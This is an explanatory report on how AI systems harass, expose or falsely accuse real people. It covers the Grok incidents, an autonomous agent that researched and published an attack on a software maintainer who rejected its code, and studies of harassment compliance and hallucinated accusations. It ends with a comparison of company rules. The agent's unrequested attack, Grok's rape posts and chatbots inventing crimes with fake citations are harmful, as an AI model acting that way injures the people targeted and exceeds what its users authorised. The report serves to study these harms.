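Doe's ex-boyfriend and Florence had to distribute the software's output themselves, but xAI's own account published Grok's. On 8 July 2025, X users asked the chatbot for violent fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and former candidate for the state legislature who argued about politics on the site. Grok posted graphic descriptions of Stancil being raped. It also answered a user who asked how to break into his home.

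xAI had recently changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. One new line told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on the day of the posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text.

In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a related set of instructions, which it said had been active for about 16 hours because of a faulty software update. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said they led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, to keep its replies engaging. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

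This is a plausible explanation of why Grok wrote the posts, but not of how they became public. The people asking about Stancil wanted something vicious, and a chatbot told to match their tone would tend to produce it. xAI also let the account publish the posts without any check that could catch a rape scene about a named man. Six months later, the sexualized images reached the public in the same way, as replies that Grok posted on request.

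Any of these users could have written the posts themselves, but Grok wrote them fluently and instantly, and published them under the platform's official chatbot account rather than the user's name. That probably made taking part feel less risky. xAI could have prevented the episode by testing the new instructions on hostile threads before using them, or by filtering replies about real people. Stancil said publicly that he was willing to sue. The company apologized and withdrew the instructions, but did not name anyone as responsible.

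### An agent that nobody seems to have told to attack

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh. The users who targeted Stancil had requested the output they got, but MJ Rathbun's operator denies asking for any such attack.

When the operator came forward, they also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, and Shambaugh published it. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not let humans or other AIs bully it. It also contained instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information, but none to research or attack people who rejected the agent's code.

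It is reassuring that the operator does not appear to have built a harassment tool, but worrying that many people give their agents a slightly cocky personality and few would expect it to lead to this. The file probably contributed, because an agent told to push back when bullied can easily interpret a rejection as bullying, but one incident is not enough to be sure. Running the same agent many times with and without those lines would be a reasonable test.

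The agent persisted in a quarrel that most people would have dropped. A human contributor whose code is rejected may complain in the discussion, but rarely studies the maintainer's history and writes an essay about his character. An agent can do that quickly and with almost no effort. The post also persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly from people who had read its post but not his response.

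The operator could have limited the damage after publication by switching the agent off, but according to Shambaugh, the agent kept running for another six days. The agent posted an apology, and the operator has remained anonymous.

### How readily models comply

Neither these cases nor published tests establish how often a current model would agree to help harass a particular person. Two older studies give some idea. One, *AgentHarm* (2024), is a set of 110 harmful tasks for AI agents in eleven categories, including harassment. Its main finding was that leading models of the time often carried out harmful tasks even when nobody had tried to get around their safeguards.

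*Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (2025) measured how often a model playing a harasser would abuse another model playing the victim over several turns of conversation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, produced abuse in roughly 57% to 64% of attempts, and in about 96% after the researchers retrained it to do so. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced abuse in more than 98% of attempts with or without retraining. These rates come from deliberate attacks on long-superseded models, with simulated victims, so they don't show how likely today's ChatGPT or Gemini would be to help a stalker.

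A better test would use invented people with realistic jobs, families and social media accounts, so that the model had someone identifiable to target without putting a real person at risk. It would pair each abusive request with a legitimate one that looked similar, such as a victim's complaint to an employer, to catch models that refuse both. It would also have to include requests like the ones Dadig and Doe's ex-boyfriend reportedly made. Dadig reportedly wanted advice about meeting women, and the ex-boyfriend wanted an analysis of his breakup. Neither man needed to ask for help with harassment, so a test made up of openly abusive prompts would miss both requests.

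## Why do chatbots accuse real people of things they did not do?

Chatbots also falsely accuse people when nobody is trying to harm them, such as when a user only wants to know who someone is or whether a rumour is true. These accusations often have more than one cause. The model may have little information about the person, treat an unfamiliar name as a familiar one, confuse two people, misreport what a web page says, or follow a suggestion in the question.

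### Too few facts

A model's training text may mention Einstein's birthday thousands of times and a town councillor's only once, in an obituary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain how this rarity can lead a model to make up an answer. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

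A model can often work out the plural of a word it has never encountered, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name or career, because birthdays follow no pattern. If the date is missing from the training text, there is one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The model could write "I don't know", but the first stage of training does little to encourage that. It adjusts the model to match the training text as closely as possible, and people who write about birthdays mostly state a date.

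To estimate how often the model will be wrong, Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Statisticians have long used this kind of count to estimate how much is missing from a sample. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belonged to species she saw only once. The chance that her next bird belongs to a species she hasn't recorded is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been through this first stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

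The exact result is a lower bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once, and W is the number of possible wrong answers. δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in the text. With s at 20%, 364 possible wrong dates, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%.

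A model that wrote only true statements could also be used to judge whether a statement is true. The proof uses this link to show that writing is at least as hard as judging, with an error rate at least roughly twice the error rate in judging. No one can judge whether a stated birthday is correct for a person they have never heard of, so the model has to make mistakes when it writes such a birthday.

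Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the basic bound in an earlier version of this theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), becomes uninformative once the training corpus passes a certain size, without a further assumption. A bigger limitation here is that accusations differ from birthdays. "Has he been convicted of fraud?" has only one wrong answer, so W is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Guilt also has a pattern. Most people have no fraud conviction, so a model that always answered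 "no" would rarely be wrong. The birthday argument therefore explains why the details of a false accusation are wrong better than it explains why the model made an accusation at all.

### False familiarity

Some models decline by default to answer questions about unfamiliar people. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how this works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The researchers found internal activity that leads the model to decline, and other activity that responds to familiar names and suppresses the refusal. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a man they had made up, the model declined. When they artificially activated the familiarity signal, it began to invent things about him, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*.

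This is good evidence that the signal causes the behaviour, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the signal. But the evidence comes from one small model, and later models may work differently.

A model can recognize a name without having much information about the person. According to VentureBeat, a model may answer confidently about a known figure but decline to answer about an obscure one. If so, the people most at risk may be those in between, such as journalists, law professors and small-town mayors. Their names appear often enough for a model to recognize them, but few texts describe their lives.

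When a model has few facts about a person, it may fill in what is typical of similar people. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) notes that models tend to group rarely mentioned individuals together and may invent attributes when a prompt contains little to tell them apart. That could make accusations more common than the true rate of misconduct would suggest, because misconduct attracts so much coverage. Most councillors never do anything scandalous, but one who does is written about far more than one who does routine work.

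### People who appear in the wrong story

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist from Tübingen, spent years reporting on criminal trials. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would present his articles. It described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on widowers, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). These were the crimes and histories of defendants whose trials he had covered. Futurism adds that Copilot also gave his address, phone number and directions to his home.

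Bernklau's name and the crimes appeared together repeatedly in real articles, but Copilot got his role wrong. German newspapers usually withhold defendants' full names, so the reporter's may well have been the only full name on the page, which would have made the mistake easier. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* warns that lawyers and judges could suffer the same confusion. The same could happen to witnesses and victims.

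A simpler cause is that chatbots confuse people who have the same or similar names. Google's AI Overview, for example, wrongly called the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac a sex offender, apparently after confusing him with another man. Models struggle to tell such people apart even when that is their only task. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, had two Claude models judge whether each of 372 pairs of similar author names belonged to one person. The models agreed on only 157 pairs (42%), and for 96 of those their shared answer was "unsure". Both models confidently merged two researchers surnamed Kim who had different given names but shared coauthors.

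Those pairs were borderline cases, so 42% is a poor estimate for ordinary names. A system can do much better if it has a separate step for deciding whom or what a name refers to. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a database of facts extracted from a language model, has such a step, and 98% of its decisions to treat identically named entries as the same thing were correct. But those entries include cities and other things as well as people, and a 2% error rate would still be high if each error could falsely label someone a sex offender.

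### Faulty summaries of real pages

Web search makes gaps in the training data matter less, because the chatbot can retrieve a page about the person. It still has to summarize the page correctly, and Copilot may have failed to do so in Bernklau's case. Outsiders can't tell how much of Copilot's answer came from retrieved articles and how much from training.

*Phantom Merge* (2026) defines several ways an agent can gather evidence about multiple people or things, choose one, and describe it wrongly. The agent may attach a fact about another candidate to the chosen one, or treat a condition in the user's request as a fact about the chosen one. Suppose a user asks for the name of the builder in her town who went to prison for fraud. The agent reads only accurate pages and finds three builders, none with a criminal record, but it picks one and reports that he went to prison.

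Errors in summaries seem to be common. Tests by the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases, according to Voronoi. That figure covers all kinds of news, so it does not measure how often summaries accuse the wrong person. One summary that did so led to a US lawsuit. ChatGPT said that a real legal complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, but the complaint had nothing to do with him.

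### Questions that suggest the answer

In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, questioned a Google representative at a hearing about false claims that Gemma had generated about the activist Robby Starbuck. Gemma is a family of Google models intended for developers. Fortune (2025) reported that after the hearing, Blackburn learned how Gemma answered the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?"

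Gemma's answer included the claim that during Blackburn's 1987 campaign for the state senate, a state trooper had said she pressured him to get prescription drugs for her and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. Blackburn wrote to Google that none of this was true and that she ran in 1998, not 1987. The answer also included links to news articles, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories, according to BusinessGhana's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*.

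The question sets a topic without asserting that she did anything. In the training text, a question like this is probably followed by an account of a scandal more often than by a plain "no". Once the answer begins with an accusation, it needs a date, an accuser and a source, and the model can generate all of these as easily as a birthday.

A chatbot may accept a false claim in the prompt and invent details to support it. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (2026) gives an example from Falcon-7B, a small, old model. Told that Barack Obama won Miss Teen USA in 1997, the model repeated the claim and described him as a high school student at the time. When the prompt attributed the claim to MIT Technology Review, the model added that the magazine's results confirmed it. Current models would surely reject this example, but an invented conviction of a little-known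 accountant is much harder to recognize as false.

Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers or for factual questions, according to Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*. It withdrew the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers through its programming interface. In a second letter, which her office published as *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn objected to Google's claims that such hallucinations were unavoidable and that the withdrawal was enough.

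Blackburn's first claim is well supported. Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only in models that have had no further training. Even a crude system could avoid them by answering from a fixed list of facts and otherwise responding "I don't know." Her second objection is also fair, because a developer could still build Gemma into a product for the public. In Google's favour, a press report quoted by Slashdot noted that fabrications like this are easy to find if one looks for them, and that AI Studio has settings that can make them more likely. That bears on how many ordinary users would have received the answer, but the model could evidently produce it.

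### How often models guess

The best current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions on more than 40 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it cannot give the right answer. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

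| Model | Developer | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate is calculated only from the questions it did not get right, so it does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and guessed wrong on 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of the whole test. Gemini 4 Argon answered fewer questions correctly, 48%, but was wrong on only about 2% of the test.

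A model's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave a rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%, as Fortune (2026) reported. Artificial Analysis measured something different and got 50%. A reader who saw only one company's figure would think either that the problem was almost solved or that the model was hopeless.

Few hallucination tests concern people specifically. OpenAI's PersonQA does, but the latest results that are easy to find are from April 2025, when OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini models had hallucination rates of 16%, 33% and 48%, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. All three models are long out of date. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared a model's account of a real woman's past with her records and found that, on 96.7% of the days it described,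 the model included scenes that the records did not support. However, a memoir calls for scenes, and unsupported scenes of everyday events, such as a breakfast, are not accusations.

None of these tests shows how often a current chatbot accuses an innocent person of a crime. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark, does offer a workable definition of failure as a response that is both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. It accepts damaging statements that appear to be true.

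### Declining, checking and correcting

The most promising remedy is to train models to decline to answer when they are unsure. Google's results show that a leading model can do this and still answer most questions. OpenAI has also changed this behaviour in its models. On a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time, compared with 1% for the older o4-mini.

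Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. On a test with a 90% confidence threshold, a right answer would earn one point and a wrong one would lose nine, so a model with 80% confidence would do better to decline. They consider it impractical to base the penalty on the real harm an error would do, because that varies with the user and the purpose. Accusations of crime seem a reasonable exception, because a false report of a conviction can lead to someone losing a job, while a wrong birthday is a nuisance. A reporter will sometimes get no answer about a mayor's genuine conviction as a result, but can look it up.

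Declining to answer does little to prevent mix-ups, since a model that has confused two people may have plenty of evidence for its claim. Preventing them requires checking sources. The easiest check is whether a cited link exists, which would have caught Gemma's dead links, but it is better to check whether the page supports the claim. Bernklau's articles were real and described the crimes, so a system would also have to check who committed them. These checks are worth the extra time and computing power when an answer accuses a named person, even if the product skips them for low-stakes answers such as restaurant recommendations.

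A single false statement is hard to correct because a model has no entry for Bernklau that an engineer can edit. Staufer describes a model's associations as statistical, and points out that developers must establish which facts about a person it has memorized before they can remove any. An invented crime may not be among those facts, because the model can generate it anew each time someone asks. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft's attempts to remove the false claims about Bernklau worked only temporarily.

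### Blocking a name

A blunt remedy is to stop a chatbot from writing a person's name at all. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up, and soon found that it did the same for Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A hard-coded filter outside the model caused this, according to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database.

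Some of the names were blocked for obvious reasons. ChatGPT had claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, but he was actually a whistleblower. TechSpot reported that he threatened to sue in 2023 and OpenAI added the filter. ChatGPT had also falsely linked Turley, a law professor, to a sexual harassment scandal. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* interprets the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats.

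A block of this kind stops the chatbot from repeating the falsehood, but it also stops it from saying anything else about the person. ChatGPT could no longer say that Hood had exposed bribery. The filter could not distinguish one David Mayer from another, and 404 Media noted that nobody knew which one had prompted the block. Typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt ended the conversation, so ChatGPT could not have edited the CV of an accountant called David Mayer or helped a student summarize an article that quoted Zittrain, a law professor.

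The blocks also covered only the consumer ChatGPT apps, not OpenAI's programming interface (Willison, 2024). Other companies' products built on the same models could therefore still have produced the false claims about Hood.

OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted that block within about a day, according to ZME Science. The other five blocks were still in place in early December 2024. It is unclear whether they remain, because press coverage seems to have stopped then and OpenAI does not appear to have published a list. A narrower filter could block only sentences that combine Hood's name with a prison sentence for bribery. ChatGPT could then discuss the rest of his life, though the filter would also have to allow the true sentence that he never went to prison.

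## What do AI companies' rules say about real people?

AI companies write some rules for their customers and others for their models. A usage policy lists prohibited uses of a product, and the company can suspend users who break it. A document such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the model should respond to requests.

The distinction between rules for users and rules for the model matters most when nobody means any harm. A ban on using ChatGPT for defamation could not have prevented its false claim about the Australian mayor Brian Hood, because no user was trying to defame him. Only rules for the model, and training good enough to make the model follow them, could have helped. When a vengeful former partner asks for help harassing someone, both sets of rules apply, though they don't always match.

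### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using its services for threats, intimidation, harassment, defamation or "non-consensual intimate content". Customers also may not impersonate people, or compile and distribute their private information without authorization. The policies do not define harassment or defamation. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), which summarizes the latest revision, lists changes on model training, children, high-stakes uses and national security, but none on harassment or the use of someone's likeness.

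OpenAI has published a stricter rule for images. In *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025), it told users not to edit images of any real person without that person's explicit consent.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* rank the rules for its models in the order root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but a user-level rule is a default that the user can lift by asking. The privacy rule and the ban on demeaning people for their race, religion, sexual orientation or disability are root rules, while the rule against abusing individuals is only user-level.

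These ranks and the examples below come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI has revised it several times since, most recently on 29 October 2026, when it reorganized the document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The ranking system is essentially the same, though individual examples may have changed.

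Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including developers who build its Claude models into their own software and the people who use that software. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Rights Violations* quotes a clause, as it stood in March, against collecting or misusing private information without permission, including non-public contact details, health data and biometric data. Anthropic's help page *Using agents according to our Usage Policy*, archived in December 2025, applies the policy to agents that track or profile people.

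Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. Rules make it easier for outsiders to predict how a model should respond to a request and to point out when it responds differently, but a model with good judgment may better handle a form of cruelty that no rule covers.

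| Subject | Rule | Applies to | Company and document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and threats | No threats, intimidation or harassment | Users | OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 |
| Harassment and threats | No gratuitous abuse of individuals, unless the user explicitly asks for it and no other rule forbids it | The model | OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 |
| Sexual content about real people | No nonconsensual intimate content | Users | OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 |
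| Face or voice | No use without consent in ways that could mislead people about what is authentic | Users | OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 |
| Face or voice | No editing of pictures of a real individual without explicit consent | Users | OpenAI, image guidance, July 2025 |
| False statements | No defamation | Users | OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 |
| Personal details | No private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online | The model | OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 |
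| Personal details | No collecting of non-public contact details, health data or biometric data without permission | Users | ConductAtlas, quoting Anthropic's usage policy, March 2026 |
| Personal details | No tracking of people without notice or consent, and no profiles based on sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances | Users of agents | Anthropic, agent guidance, December 2025 |
| Public figures | Information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm is allowed | The model | OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 |
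| Satire and criticism | Political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician it concerns | The model | OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 |

### A satirical poem about a president

OpenAI's Model Spec allows a model to write abuse when a user asks for it, but not unprompted. In one example, a user complains that a coworker types slowly, and the model should sympathize without mocking the coworker. In another, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation.

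The model should write the poem about the president, even though the president, unlike the professor, has not agreed to be insulted. OpenAI's rule on political persuasion permits content written for a broad audience, whichever politician it concerns. The poem could mock the president's vanity or record in office, but it could not demean the president for having a disability, because the rule against that is at root level and the user cannot override it.

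The rule on persuasion forbids a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It protects the neighbour from manipulation but doesn't protect the mayor, whom the user could still attack in a speech to the whole town.

The usage policies are less clear about the poem. They prohibit harassment and make no express exception for satire, though few people would call a single poem about a president harassment. They also prohibit political campaigning, so someone could send the poem to friends but might break the rules by printing it on a campaign leaflet.

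Anthropic's clause on private information would not prohibit the poem, since mocking a president requires no private information. The same clause also prohibits impersonating a human "by presenting results as human-generated". That wording would clearly cover chatbots like the ones James Florence used to pose as a woman he was stalking, if someone built them with Claude. Read literally, it might also cover a person who signs a poem that Claude wrote, though Anthropic probably did not intend that.

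### A dossier on a former colleague

OpenAI tells its models not to provide private or sensitive information about people, even when it is available somewhere online. A model may give out a mayor's office phone number but not the mayor's personal number. A former colleague with no public role would have at least as much protection.

In one example that comes close to a request for a dossier, a user who wants a business partnership asks for the email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company. The model should refuse to share the private details and suggest another way to approach the company. It should not collect employees' names from professional networking sites, guess their email addresses and send test messages to see which work.

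The rule is different if the user supplies the information. In another example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should produce it. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the material gains little from having it reformatted, particularly as many other tools can do the same. The model must not add restricted material.

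That reasoning works for a directory but is less convincing for a dossier. A man with two years of screenshots of his former colleague's posts already has all the information, but once a model has sorted it into her weekly routine, he knows when she will be alone at the gym. The exception also lets a stalking victim have a model organize her notes for the police, however. OpenAI is probably right to keep the exception, although it could reasonably exclude requests to work out where someone lives or when they will be in a particular place.

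The usage policies would still prohibit the man from profiling her without authorization. They also prohibit evaluating or classifying individuals based on their social behaviour or personal traits. This seems to describe the scored reports that Jane Doe's former boyfriend allegedly had ChatGPT write about her, but it also seems to describe a woman asking whether her new boyfriend's messages sound controlling. OpenAI surely doesn't want to suspend the woman for asking, so the wording is an unreliable guide to what the company will punish.

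Anthropic's guidance for agents would rule out much of the dossier too. It prohibits using an agent to monitor someone's online activities without notice or consent, or to compile a profile based on their personal circumstances. It would probably allow a list of the colleague's published articles, but it would prohibit a file on her divorce.

### A swimsuit edit of a stranger's photograph

The three prohibitions that might cover this request are worded differently, and the wording affects what each one covers. xAI already barred pornographic depictions of real people's likenesses when Grok was making images of strangers in bikinis. Most people would not call a bikini picture pornographic, so much of what Grok posted may have fallen outside that prohibition, though X or xAI might have been able to act under other rules.

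OpenAI's ban on nonconsensual "intimate" content is broader, but it is unclear whether a picture of someone in a swimsuit counts as intimate. Its ban on using someone's likeness without consent fits better if the picture is realistic enough to confuse people. That ban might not cover a cartoon of the same woman in the same bikini.

The July 2025 guidance avoids all of these problems. It forbids the edit if the woman hasn't agreed to it, so nobody has to decide how much skin is too much. But the same rule forbids brightening a wedding photograph unless everyone in it has agreed. Presumably users ignore the rule in such cases and OpenAI lets them. A company that wanted a rule it could enforce consistently might instead require consent only for edits that change a real person's body or clothing, though it would still need a way to check consent.

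OpenAI wrote in the Model Spec that it was exploring how to allow erotica for adults while drawing a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. It applies a stricter rule to sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce, even when translating or rewriting something the user supplied.

### When the user conceals the purpose

OpenAI instructs its model to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information to someone else. Most harassers, however, have no reason to reveal their purpose. When the purpose is unclear, OpenAI tells the model to usually assume good intentions and never to question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to help.

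This makes some sense, because a man who wants to frighten his former partner can lie about his intent. But it also means the rules catch careless harassers more easily than careful ones. If he asks for a letter telling her employer that she steals from customers, the model can't detect that the accusation is false. The letter violates the usage policy on defamation, but the model may write it without breaking any of its own rules.

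OpenAI acknowledges that some misuse is hard to address through the model's behaviour because it depends on what people do with the output. For misuse by users, the company relies on other measures, such as blocking certain requests, monitoring for unusual activity and responding to reports.

The 2026 version offers one modest improvement. According to Mowshowitz, it tells the model to consider how users might feel about a request on reflection, such as an angry email they might regret sending. The model can raise the point, but the user decides. That could help someone who is briefly furious, but it would do little to stop a man like Florence, who kept up his harassment for 16 years.

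The model rules also have a gap in how they treat cruelty. In one example, a user says he likes to taunt a boy at school for being gay and has run out of ideas. The model should refuse, because the taunts would demean the boy for his sexual orientation. If the user wanted taunts about the boy's haircut, only the user-level rule against abuse would plainly apply, and an explicit request can lift that rule. A sensible model would still refuse to help bully a child, and the newer value of minimizing harm supports refusing. The rules would be better with an example that settled the matter.

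Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about many of the examples added in 2026. He argues that their answers are so obvious that neither the model nor the reader learns what to do in difficult cases.

### Falsehoods and agents

The rules on accuracy are the relevant ones when a model invents an accusation without being asked to. OpenAI wants models to support any personal data they provide with citations where possible. In August 2026 it clarified how they should handle false or unsupported premises, according to the release notes. This applies to questions like the one about Senator Marsha Blackburn, which Google's Gemma answered with an invented scandal. But a model can seem to follow the citation rule without doing so, as Gemma did when it provided dead links.

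Rules for agents are newer. OpenAI introduced two in September 2025: an agent should act only within the scope its user has agreed to, and it should minimize and disclose side effects, especially irreversible ones. An agent told to fix bugs and blog about its work published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer who rejected its code. Had it followed these rules, it probably would not have done so.

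In October 2026, OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level, so the user running the agent can now waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although when he asked a Claude model about it, the answer was that it made no practical difference. It could make a difference to someone like Shambaugh, because users can accept risks to their own files but should not accept risks to a stranger's reputation. Users cannot waive the privacy rule, so it would still protect a stranger's home address.

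Anthropic addresses its agent guidance to the people who use agents. The guidance would cover an operator who told an agent to research Shambaugh's life, but it fits poorly when nobody asked for the research, which is what the operator of the agent in his case says happened.

### What companies do about violations

xAI's prohibition did not stop Grok from posting sexualized images by the million. It told users what they must not request, while the product went on fulfilling the requests. ChatGPT refused when Reuters reporters tried much the same thing, and the most likely reason is that OpenAI had built the refusal into the model or its filters. The reporters would have had no trouble typing a forbidden request into either.

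Anthropic is more open than some AI companies about how often it punishes users. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. But that total covers violations of several policies, including the one on which regions the company serves, so it doesn't show how many accounts were banned for harassment. A more useful report would give the number of accounts banned for harassing a particular person, how many of those cases began with a complaint from the victim, and how long the company took to act.

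People who don't use an AI product can still complain about how it is used, at least in principle. OpenAI promises a simple way to report misuse. Anthropic accepts reports of harmful or inaccurate output by email, according to ConductAtlas. It also accepts them through a feedback button in the product, but the button is of little use to someone who has seen only the output, such as a letter sent to her employer.

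OpenAI's policies also let suspended users appeal, and the company promises to correct mistakes. But the policies set no deadline for answering a victim's report and offer her no appeal if the company does nothing. Doe says she got only an acknowledgement. Promising victims a decision within a week, and a second review if they disagree with it, would cost little compared with training a model.

### How much the rules should forbid

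The best argument for narrow rules is that powerful people are often the first to call criticism harassment. A chatbot that refuses to write anything hostile about a named person protects a corrupt mayor as well as a schoolboy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, provided the model isn't causing significant harm. But it also states that the model should never provide certain content, such as instructions for violating personal privacy.

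OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against concentrating control of AI in a few hands. By the same reasoning, a few companies should be reluctant to decide what voters may write about their officials. Such limits would affect a skilled satirist less than someone who writes badly or is working in a second language, who may need a chatbot to write a complaint that anyone will read.

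Supporters of broader rules can answer that a refusal doesn't silence the user, who can still write the poem or the letter himself. But the woman he accuses may lose her job, and she can't reply the way a president can, with a press office and millions of followers. Because the model doesn't know who is telling the truth, refusing a legitimate request seems safer than helping with a false accusation.

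This argument is persuasive for some kinds of output but not others. Nobody needs a realistic edited picture of a stranger in a swimsuit to hold her to account, so a broad ban on such edits blocks almost no valuable speech. The same is usually true of a private person's home address. Banning insulting opinions about a president would block a lot of valuable speech, so companies should permit them even when they are unfair.

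Public status is a less helpful guide for people who are neither clearly public nor clearly private. Shambaugh was well known to programmers who used his software and unknown to nearly everyone else. People could fairly criticize his decisions as a maintainer, but that did not make his personal life a public matter. Rules based on whether the material concerns someone's public role would be better than rules that sort people into public and private.

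Damaging factual claims about private people are the hardest case. Refusing to write any of them would be unfair to an employee with a truthful complaint, but writing them all as asked would make the model a convenient tool for smears. OpenAI bans the model from interrogating users about their motives, but the model can still ask what happened, when, and who else saw it. An honest employee can usually answer, and the answers improve the complaint. A liar can invent answers, but they give the employer details to check.

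## How can a system tell that text is aimed at a real person?

A company can enforce a rule about real people only if its software recognizes text about them. Suppose a user types, "Write something about Piglet that will make her dread Monday." The software has to work out that Piglet is a person rather than an animal, that she is real rather than fictional, that the text would hurt her, and that the user wants her or her colleagues to see it. If it got each of these right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right only about 66% of the time.

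### Finding the person

Software has been able to pick full names out of text for decades, but people seldom use full names for those they know well. They write "my ex" or a nickname once, then "she" for the next twenty messages. The software has to link every "she" to the right woman, which it can't do from the latest message alone.

In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on Instagram messages that teenagers had donated for research. The detector was more likely to miss harassment when the message only implied its target. One missed message, as the researchers paraphrased it, called "her pictures" hideous, and someone following the conversation would have known whose pictures these were.

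Once the software has found a mention of a person, it has to decide whether that person is real. A web search will confirm that a senator exists, but a search for a dental nurse may find nothing, just as it would for an invented character. It may also find a different nurse with the same name. Details the user provides, such as "my manager", a street address or a pasted message thread, are often better evidence. Even these prove little, since a novelist might supply all of them.

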